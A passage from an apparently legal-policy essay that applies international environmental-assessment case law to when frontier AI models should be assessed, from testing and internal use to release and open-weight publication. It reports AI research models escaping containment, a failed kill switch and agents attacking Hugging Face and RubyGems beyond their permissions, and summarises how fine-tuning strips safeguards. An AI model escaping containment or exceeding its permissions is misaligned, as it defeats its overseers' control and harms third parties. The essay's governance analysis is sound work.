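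However, on 20 September another OpenAI research model escaped, this time from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI had spent part of August strengthening these defences. An outside check before the run might have found the weakness, but it might well have missed it. OpenAI's engineers know their systems far better than officials do, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) shows how few officials Europe has for such work.

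The reply also wrongly treats containment and assessment as alternatives. The law requires a pulp mill to have both a plant to treat its waste water and an assessment of whether that plant is good enough.

Containment affects how much assessment a test needs. If the test runs on computers with no outside connection, a preliminary check may find no significant risk, in which case no full assessment is due. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, but this excludes the time needed to notice a problem and give the order.

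### When staff start using the model

Containment helps much less once a company's staff start using a model, because the model needs access to real systems to be useful. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter in a legal commentary, gives examples of how early staff use can begin. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. Anthropic gave its staff versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model. Some models are only ever used inside the company.

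Internal use is harder to classify than testing because it comes before release, yet a model that writes the company's code is already doing the work it was built for. The nearest equivalent in *Pulp Mills* is the opening of the Botnia mill in November 2007. If Model M's developer uses it in-house, the model has begun operating, even though no customer can buy access to it. An assessment of that operation has to come before in-house use starts. If the company never releases Model M, an assessment tied to release would never take place.

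Companies use internal models to build their successors, and Pistillo cites the concern that this could speed up AI development until people can no longer understand or control the results. The EU's code of practice for developers lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Much of this harm would reach other countries only through a later model, so the legal case for assessing internal use for this reason again depends on treating linked steps together. The case is simpler where an internal model could directly damage systems abroad, as the agents in July did during a test.

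### The European dispute over testing

The most detailed legal argument about this stage is in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the United States would normally be the state of origin and the EU a neighbour at risk. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, development and testing of a model until a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

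The texts supporting the other side are less direct. Recital 114, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's aims, calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle and for evaluations before it first goes on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat all the developer's work on a model as one lifecycle. In September, the Commission told Soares that the provider of an advanced model has duties "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

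These texts are partly compatible. Article 2(8) helps to settle whether the Act applies, while the lifecycle duties describe what a company must do for a model the Act covers. Pistillo warns against confusing the two questions. On this reading, if the company sells Model M in the EU, the Commission can ask whether it managed the risks of its tests the year before. If the company scraps Model M after a disastrous test, the Act may never have applied. Companies are most likely to scrap the models whose tests went worst, so the duty would not apply in the cases where it matters most. While a test is running, nobody can be sure whether the model will be sold or scrapped.

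A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but considered the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission likens this to a virus escaping a laboratory. The comparison describes the danger fairly, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 2(8), where the exclusion for testing before release depends on what the company has done with the model, not on where the effects appear. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but it defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that a break-in is unlikely to meet.

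The official's approach also applies only after harm has occurred. It could be used to punish someone for a careless test, but not to require an assessment beforehand.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market or goes into service. Gori compared it with the EU's product liability rules, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. With AI, regulators would have to decide whether to accept that argument on its own or examine what the company did to prevent the escape. Due diligence in international law takes the second approach.

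### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal use. The EU's Act does not, and Pistillo regards it as an open question whether the Act covers it. The simplest argument for coverage is that a company puts a system into service when it gives the system to its own staff. The Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, an American developer that let staff in a European office use Model M would come under the Act. The Act also applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output, so it might apply even if Model M ran only in the United States, as long as the company passed the results to European staff.

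The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. "Placing on the market" could be read to include a company's use of a model in its own business, and the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example. Pistillo doubts this reading because it leaves little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

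Pistillo finds a second argument more persuasive. Staff rarely use a bare model, because the company usually connects it to tools and gives it permissions, which makes it part of a system. Under recital 97, a model that its provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once that system is in service. Without this reading, the Act would leave out the most capable models while covering weaker, specialised systems that companies use in-house.

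The arguments against applying the EU AI Act to internal use rest mostly on exceptions. Recital 97 exempts a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, and a developer might claim this exemption for a model that assists its researchers.

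Pistillo reads the exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, because recital 25 separates scientific research from research aimed at products. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction, defining scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption might cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it in a laboratory, but not one that helps to build a future commercial model. The analogy is limited, as Pistillo recognises, because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider.

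On Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) exempts a company's work from the EU AI Act only until its staff start using the model. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the argument, treated planning, pretraining and post-training as outside the Act, but Pistillo's 2026 chapter leaves open whether the exemption covers all three or only some.

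In the July incident, the Act might have covered OpenAI's internal model if staff in Europe were already using it in their work, but it would not have done so if OpenAI was only testing the model. This is an odd result, because the agents would have attacked Hugging Face in the same way either way. The start of internal use is therefore a sensible deadline for an assessment, but a state at risk of harm has little reason to accept waiting until then.

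### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission may soon apply its own view to these cases. On 1 August, the day before it gained its enforcement powers, it was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, told the Act's scientific advisers that its first requests covered, among other topics, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

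On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or made a finding against either company. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

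Stanciuc adds, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory matters more than the fine does to the question of which stage must be assessed. If the Commission adopts it and the courts accept it, developers would have to assess some risks before a test, despite Article 2(8). They would still do the assessment themselves, however, and would not need permission to run the test.

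### OpenAI's autumn pause and its own reviews

OpenAI's response to the September escape went further than its August pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the new pause from 20 September to 1 October. The pause covered evaluation as well as training of the most capable models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's condition for resuming: "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

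On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that structured safety documentation be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a goal and acknowledges that the same rigour will be hard to reach for AI models.

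In November OpenAI divided its safeguards into three stages: research, staff use and release. It now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In May, by contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had applied its risk assessment process to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases".

OpenAI makes the decision at each review, so the reviews only loosely resemble a series of permits. It also chooses who sees the evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, received over a thousand transcripts of the agents' work, and praised its openness. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting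 outsiders in affected some of their drafting choices.

METR would like fuller investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, whereas the September pause lasted 11 days. In November OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations examine its safeguards and monitoring on site (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A government deciding on a permit can demand the file. Under the International Law Commission's articles, it must also share the relevant information with states likely to be harmed, a duty OpenAI does not have.

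OpenAI can withhold approval from its own models, and it has done so. On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". So the company's reviews are more than a formality. But the reviewers work for the company, which loses money when they refuse a model, and they can approve one without any official's agreement.

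A government could build on these stages by requiring the company to file each review and giving officials time to object or set conditions. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that one condition could be to restrict internet access until the company has dealt with a safety problem.

A government that copied OpenAI's stages exactly, however, would leave a gap, because the first review takes place when a model leaves research. The September escape happened before that point, and the July attack apparently did too. The government would need to make an earlier decision, before the first reinforcement learning or test run in which a model can act through software tools. The documentation that OpenAI proposed in September would supply much of the evidence. For Model M, that decision would fall soon after pretraining, and the company would have to wait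 for it before letting the model run code.

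## Release, and monitoring afterwards

Governments that regulate advanced models mostly apply their rules when the developer makes the model available outside the company, which happens after the first test. By then an assessor can test the finished model instead of predicting what it will be like.

### The case for assessing at release

At release, an assessor can measure Model M's dangerous abilities, which could be predicted only within a wide range before pretraining. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and Maier (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at breaking into software during post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. An early assessor might have predicted the rise, but only a test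 could show that one version solved 90.5% of the company's break-in tasks.

Much of the risk also depends on choices the developer makes late, such as who may use the model, which tools it connects to and which requests it refuses. Most exposure begins at release. A few thousand employees may use a model in-house, but a hosted service can have customers in nearly every country on its first day.

In the *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice treated the start of operations as the decisive act. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had signed a treaty in 1977 to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped its share of the work in 1989, saying the project endangered its environment and Budapest's water supply. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory in November 1991. In October 1992 it dammed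 the river and took between 80 and 90% of the water for its own use before returning it to the main channel. The judges held by nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build the substitute, but by ten to five that it had not been entitled to operate it. A developer's government might argue, by analogy, that it owes other states nothing until Model M goes on sale.

The analogy is weak because Czechoslovakia broke the law by taking water from a shared river, which it could not do until it closed the dam, and the judges were not deciding when an assessment was due. In *Pulp Mills*, by contrast, Uruguay broke its duties by authorizing construction too early. The Danube case also shows why waiting is costly. The Court noted that the main works were almost finished when Czechoslovakia acted, and that leaving them idle would have meant considerable financial losses.

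An assessment required only at release also comes too late to guard against theft of the weights or dangerous tests like OpenAI's in July 2026, and it never happens if the company never releases the model.

### What developers must have ready

According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the statute, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving outsiders access mainly for testing does not count as deployment. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A smaller company's report need only cover basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results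 and the part that outside evaluators played.

The compute counted toward SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes after the original training run, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. However, the developer decides when a model has been modified substantially enough to need a new report, and explains how it decides in the safety framework that large companies must publish. Under the International Law Commission's articles, by contrast, a major change needs the state's permission, so the state must have some say in what counts as one.

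SB 53 deals with internal use separately. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public can't request these summaries.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor first signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act uses the same compute threshold as California's law, requires the same kind of report before or at deployment, and does not cover companies that only host or build on other developers' models. Large developers will send their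 safety reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The original bill had given this role to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires more. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs can rely on it to show that it complies with the AI Act. For the most powerful models, the company must finish a full risk assessment before release, conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, and explain why in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report is due by release, although a company acting in good faith may send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

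| Rules | What a large developer must have by release | Can an authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A published framework and a published report summarising its risk assessments | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as in California | No |
| Code of practice (EU) | A framework, a full risk assessment, a finding that the risk is acceptable, and a report to the AI Office | Not beforehand, but the Commission can later order restrictions or withdrawal under the AI Act |

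So none of these rules requires an official to approve Model M before its release. In California and New York, the report may appear at the same time as the model. A California Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. California can act against a developer that misleads the public about that risk, but the statute gives no agency the power to stop the release of a model whose developer has described its dangers honestly. New York's new office may write rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A rule letting the office block a release would probably go beyond implementing a disclosure law.

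These laws also set a much higher threshold for harm than international law does. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An attack that closed one foreign hospital for a week and killed ten patients would fall well below that threshold, yet it would almost certainly be "significant" harm to the other state. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law has no procedure for warning a foreign government.

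These laws are therefore only modest evidence for a customary duty to assess AI models at release. They show that legislators think release is a sensible time to ask for an assessment, but not that any state believes it owes one to its neighbours.

### Pulp Mills and the Danube on activities already under way

The general rule in *Pulp Mills* also requires monitoring after a project opens, though the International Court of Justice did not specify whether the company or the government must do it. The Court was more specific about the Botnia mill, because the river treaty applied there. Uruguay had to keep monitoring the plant and make sure Botnia complied with Uruguayan regulations and the river commission's standards. Both governments also had to let the commission do its own monitoring. Under this approach, a company's private log of its model's behaviour would not be enough, because the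 state has to be able to act on the results.

The Court added that if the commission's water standards turned out not to suit that stretch of river, the two governments should review them. Monitoring can therefore show that the limits are wrong even when the plant is keeping to them. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it had approved Model M because of a low score on a test that later proved unreliable.

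The Danube judgment concerns standards that change after an activity has begun. Environmental law had developed a good deal between the 1977 treaty and the 1997 judgment, and Hungary argued that this had ended the treaty. *Norms, Standards, and the Elusive Nomenclature of the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Judgment* (2022) points out that the Court agreed the law had changed but rejected Hungary's conclusion. The two states had to give the new standards "proper weight", both in new activities and "when continuing with activities begun in the past". In practice they had to "look afresh" at the operating power plant's effects on the environment, according to the Court's press release, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997).

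A government therefore can't rely indefinitely on release-day standards for a hosted model. Suppose Model M's developer still sells access three years after release, and regulators have since learned to test for cooperation between agents, which the July 2026 attack showed to be dangerous. The government should then take the newer tests into account, even though the model hasn't changed.

This reading has two limits. The treaty's articles required both states to protect water and nature continually, which allowed new standards to be considered, so a state with no such treaty could argue that the ruling doesn't bind it. Giving a standard proper weight is also less than applying it in full. Still, the Court's wording was general, and *Pulp Mills* later made monitoring part of the law for all states.

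Weeramantry (1997), in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Weeramantry*, went further than his colleagues, arguing that an environmental impact assessment itself continues for as long as a large project operates, because no study made beforehand can anticipate every danger. He cited the Trail Smelter tribunal, which had ordered the smelter to install sulphur dioxide recorders and report regularly. His reasoning suits AI well because forecasts about a model are so uncertain. But this was one judge's opinion, and in 2010 the Court kept assessment and monitoring apart, with assessment coming before the project and monitoring after it starts. The distinction is useful in practice because monitoring a model costs relatively little and can go on all the time, whereas a full assessment takes months and may involve other governments. A regulator therefore has to know when monitoring should lead to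 a full assessment.

### What a developer can see, and what should trigger a new assessment

Requests to a hosted model pass through computers that the developer controls, so software can scan the requests for signs of misuse and staff can suspend accounts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), for example, describes how Anthropic caught hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude against about thirty organisations around the world. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims, though the hackers had already succeeded in a few cases.

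The developer can also learn from incidents that customers report, and it can repeat its own tests. Repeating them is worthwhile because better tools or more computing time per task can extend a model's abilities even if its weights stay the same.

Governments currently receive little of this information. SB 53 requires regular summaries about internal use of models but not about public use. After release, developers mainly have to report "critical safety incidents" to California, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of the weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and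 materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into a foreign company's systems and hurt nobody, the state might never receive a report.

The EU code has a better list of triggers. A company that has signed it must update its risk report when:

- the model's abilities change materially, for example through more training, new tools or more computing time per task;
- people begin to use the model in materially different ways;
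- the model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new evidence shows that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. The code also calls for an update at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions.

Near misses belong on any such list because they reveal nearly as much about risk as disasters do. Incidents with similar models are sensible to include too. When OpenAI's models left a test environment and reached the RubyGems library in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, developers of comparable models had reason to check theirs.

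The simplest way for a regulator to separate these findings from routine misuse is to compare them with the first assessment. Suppose the assessors expected fraudsters to open several hundred accounts a month with Model M's developer, and staff close about that many. The developer may need to police accounts better, but the assessment was right. Now suppose the assessors estimated that the model would succeed in fewer than 20% of attempts to break into simulated company networks, and a new tool made by an outside firm raises that rate to 60%. The government approved the service on an assumption that no longer holds, so it should require a new assessment. It should also restrict the model until the new assessment is finished, because the service is already running and other states would otherwise bear the risk in the meantime.

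### Where monitoring fails

Monitoring a hosted model has gaps. An attacker can split a task into requests that each look harmless, or spread it over several companies' models. The developer sees its model's answers but usually not what customers do with them. If the harm is sudden, there may be no clear sign of it before the damage occurs.

The evidence in *Pulp Mills* shows how hard it is to trace harm to its source. Argentina's scientists tested the river after the mill opened and found nonylphenols, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, near the plant. Uruguay denied that the mill used them, and the Court found no clear evidence linking the chemicals to the mill. Argentina also pointed to a fish with raised levels of dioxins, but that species migrates over long distances and many other factories stood along the river. A government whose power grid has been attacked would have similar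 trouble proving which model the attackers used, or whether they could have carried out the attack without one. The developer's logs may settle the matter if the model is hosted, but the developer has no logs when an attacker runs a published model on private machines.

The developer of a hosted model can act on what it finds, and in the EU the Commission can order it to withdraw the model. Withdrawal becomes harder in practice as more customers depend on the service. Nobody can withdraw published weights. People can still study them and discover that the model is more dangerous than anyone thought, but nobody can correct every copy.

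This also changes the legal duty. Uruguay had to monitor the Botnia mill so that it could make Botnia comply, but with published weights there is no single operator to regulate. The ruling on the Danube dams is similarly hard to apply, because it concerns states that continue an activity. Once a developer publishes its weights, its own part is nearly over, and the people who run the copies, often in other countries, continue the activity.

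The remaining duty is mostly to warn. The International Law Commission's articles require states to exchange information about an activity while it goes on and, if they consider it appropriate, after it has ended. They also require the state of origin to notify others of an emergency without delay. Warnings have some value, because a power company that knows what a published model can do may repair its systems in time. But the states at risk still bear the cost of prevention.

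The size of very large open models allows one partial check on misuse after release. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a user needs around 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the weights. Most people who want to run the full model will have to rent this equipment, and a government could require the companies that rent it out to look for misuse. However, smaller compressed versions would escape this check, and a hostile state can use its own computers.

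### The two release dates of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro through its apps and hosted service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of an earlier open model, Kimi K3, with much more computing power spent on post-training.

For twelve days Moonshot could have corrected a mistake. If outsiders had shown that the model was helping criminals attack hospitals, the company could have blocked those requests or closed the service, and withheld the weights. From 4 November, with the weights public, it could block requests or end access only for its own customers.

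*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training because it was going to publish the weights. Maier explains that the test gave the model the source code of real programs such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published version 81%, so the removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. The published model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

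An assessment should contain this sort of comparison because it measures an alternative, but few developers publish anything like it. It also shows that Moonshot could have chosen a version with K3's level of hacking skill, or kept the model behind the hosted service.

Moonshot defended its decision by noting that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. It argued that open access also helps defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review.

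The comparison with closed models offers limited reassurance, because a closed model whose developer can monitor its users and shut it off carries less risk than an open model with the same score. Moonshot had a better argument available, since by its own count a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. If criminals can already download a slightly stronger model, K3.1 Pro adds less danger. But if every developer reasons this way, each may publish a model slightly below the current best, and overall risk can keep rising without any single release appearing responsible.

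### Whether publishing weights needs its own assessment

The purpose test drawn from *Pulp Mills* doesn't clearly separate publication from the rest of the project. If Model M's developer planned from the start to publish the weights, publication is as much a part of the project as the hosted service, and a broad enough first assessment could have covered both. The developer's lawyers could add that publication doesn't change the model, so a second assessment would repeat the first while delaying researchers and small companies that can't afford a hosted service or don't want to send their data to one.

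SB 53 may unintentionally support that view. It requires a report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. If the developer had sold Model M for a month before releasing the weights, it could argue that the model was no longer new and needed no second report. The wording doesn't settle the point, but publishing the weights is probably better read as a new deployment, because the law's definition of deploying mentions modification and copying, which a hosted service largely prevents.

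The reason for a separate assessment is that publishing the weights can undo safeguards the first one relied on. An assessment of a hosted service normally finds the risk acceptable partly because the model refuses certain requests, staff can suspend accounts, and the company can shut the service down. Publication removes the last two safeguards, and outsiders can often train away the refusals. Publication is therefore a major change under Article 6 of the Commission's articles, even if the weights stay the same, unless the first assessment examined it in detail with measurements of the finished model. An assessment made before pretraining could not have done that because there was no finished model to measure.

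Publication is also the last point at which anyone can use the results of an assessment to prevent harm. Good monitoring can partly make up for a poor assessment after an ordinary release, but not after publication, so this decision deserves stricter questions than any other in the sequence. Assessors should test the model with its refusals removed and assume that users will have better tools in a few years. They should also compare publication with the alternatives, such as hosting the model for longer, publishing a smaller model, or publishing one trained on data with more of the dangerous material removed.

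How much this would delay a developer depends on when the developer starts the assessment. It could start on the day the hosted service opens, and evidence from monitoring that service would help answer the assessors' questions. If the state of origin notified other countries on the same day, they could reply while customers were already using the model. The Commission's articles would give those countries up to six months to reply, while Moonshot's plan left them twelve days.

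## Fine-tuning by others: an effect of the first project or a new one

Once Model M's weights are public, someone its developer has never heard of could make the model dangerous. In the running example, an outsider in another country trains the downloaded model for eleven hours on 64 chips, which costs between about $1,000 and $2,100 at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour assumed for pretraining. The altered model might then help someone damage a third country's power grid. The government of the country where the developer built and published Model M and the government of the country where the outsider changed it could both have assessed the risk beforehand, but each could say that the other was responsible for doing so.

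### What later training can undo or add

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can largely reverse this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only try to increase the work required. Fine-tuning tends to undo ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, where each step is one adjustment of the model's weights. Methods designed to resist tampering have lasted several hundred steps at best in tests by researchers other than their inventors.

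Such attacks may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attacking the largest models takes far more equipment and skill, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the danger from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. But the outsider's $2,000 is a modest sum, so expertise may be the bigger obstacle.

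According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. Only one skilled group has to remove the safeguards and publish the altered weights for anyone with suitable computers to run them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

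Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets reduced the effect of a model's safety training. A hospital that trained Model M on its own records could make the model less safe without realising it.

There is less evidence on how much dangerous ability a small run can add. Casper and colleagues report that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning have raised some models well above their advertised performance. As far as they know, OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) is the only leading open model whose developer tested it with deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release and reported the results.

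Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of closed models, because some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as to Meta's open model Llama-2. It argues that restricting open weights therefore doesn't fix the underlying weakness. The technique does work on both kinds of model, but a hosted service keeps the altered model on the developer's computers, where the developer can inspect the training data and delete the result. There is also usually only one state of origin, because the fine-tuning runs on the developer's own computers.

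### Leaving the knowledge out

Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data is the defence that best resists later training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers filtered out text about biological hazards. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the related abilities through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

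One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, which for Model M would be under a day and a half of a 145-day run. It also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for very narrow topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It may be hard to apply to hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

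Even if tenfold resistance meant that the outsider needed ten times the compute to alter Model M, the bill would be at most about $21,000. Filtering might hinder an attacker more by forcing them to find good training data of their own, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

Filtering has to come before pretraining, so the first assessment of a model that its developer might publish should consider what outsiders could do to it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate how much more dangerous a planned model would be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference grows with model size.

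### Oil wells and a railway

If foreseeable fine-tuning is an effect of Model M, the developer's state must assess it along with the model's other effects. If each fine-tuning run is a new project, the state where the fine-tuner works must assess it. Courts have recently disagreed on a similar question about oil.

In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a plan to extract oil from six wells in southern England over twenty years. The council had approved the plan after an assessment that covered emissions at the site but not those from burning the oil elsewhere. The court held, by three votes to two, that the approval was unlawful. Both sides agreed that buyers would inevitably refine and burn the oil, and the council had itself estimated the emissions. The majority held that refining did not break the causal link between extracting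 the oil and the emissions from burning it, because refining changes neither the oil's basic nature nor its intended use.

The first judge to hear the case had worried that the assessment of a steelworks would then have to cover the emissions of the cars and aircraft made from its steel. The majority replied that steel has many possible uses, so an authority might reasonably conclude that it could not meaningfully estimate those emissions. Lord Sales, dissenting, thought it wrong for a local planning authority to take over a question that central government deals with through national policy. That objection is weaker for Model M, because a national government would probably make the decision.

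The EFTA Court (2025), which interprets European economic law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, took a similar view of Norwegian oil and gas. Norway's government pointed out that industry uses some oil as a raw material instead of burning it. The judges answered that an effect need only be likely, and that a project's developer who was unsure of the final use could estimate a range. They relied on earlier cases about a second railway track and an expanded airport, where the effect to be assessed was extra traffic that nobody could have been certain of in advance.

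Norway also argued that if it produced less oil, other countries might produce more, so the net effect was hard to work out. The court held that an assessment must cover the project's own effects, although the developer may add a net analysis. Developers of open models make a similar argument when they say that criminals could use a rival's model instead. By analogy, they could include that comparison in the assessment but could not use it as a reason to leave out the harm from their own model.

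Eight days later, the US Supreme Court took the opposite approach under NEPA, the statute at issue in the breeder reactor case. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The board's assessment ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to extracts from the opinion in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. A lower court still found the assessment inadequate because it did not sufficiently cover the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

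The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that an agency may now leave out the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, particularly if the agency has no authority over them and third parties would start them. Courts must largely defer to the agency about which effects to include. The agency may still have to study distant effects of its own project, such as polluted run-off that harms fish many miles away.

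The ruling has weaknesses. The Court reasoned that other agencies would assess the drilling and refining, but Kranz and Perls note that it gave no evidence for this. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part III* (2024), a blog post written before the decision, argued that even in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, a third party's foreseeable act generally doesn't remove a defendant's liability. If so, it is odd for such an act to remove a mere duty to study the harm.

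Under the reasoning in *Seven County*, the outsider's eleven hours of fine-tuning look like a separate project, because someone else does the work later and in another country. But the board in that case had no power over drilling or refining, and the railway would have had to accept any freight customers brought. Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, would have decided the case on the ground that the board could not reject the railway over the freight it would carry. By contrast, a government that had to approve the publication of Model M could refuse because of what outsiders might do with it.

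Norway was in a similar position. Its ministry could refuse permission for a field or limit how much was extracted, and the EFTA Court stressed that this was the ministry's last chance to do either. The European decisions are therefore the better guide for a government that controls publication. None of the three rulings interprets customary international law, but in its 2025 climate opinion the International Court of Justice also expected states to assess downstream effects.

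### Why a model is harder to assess than oil

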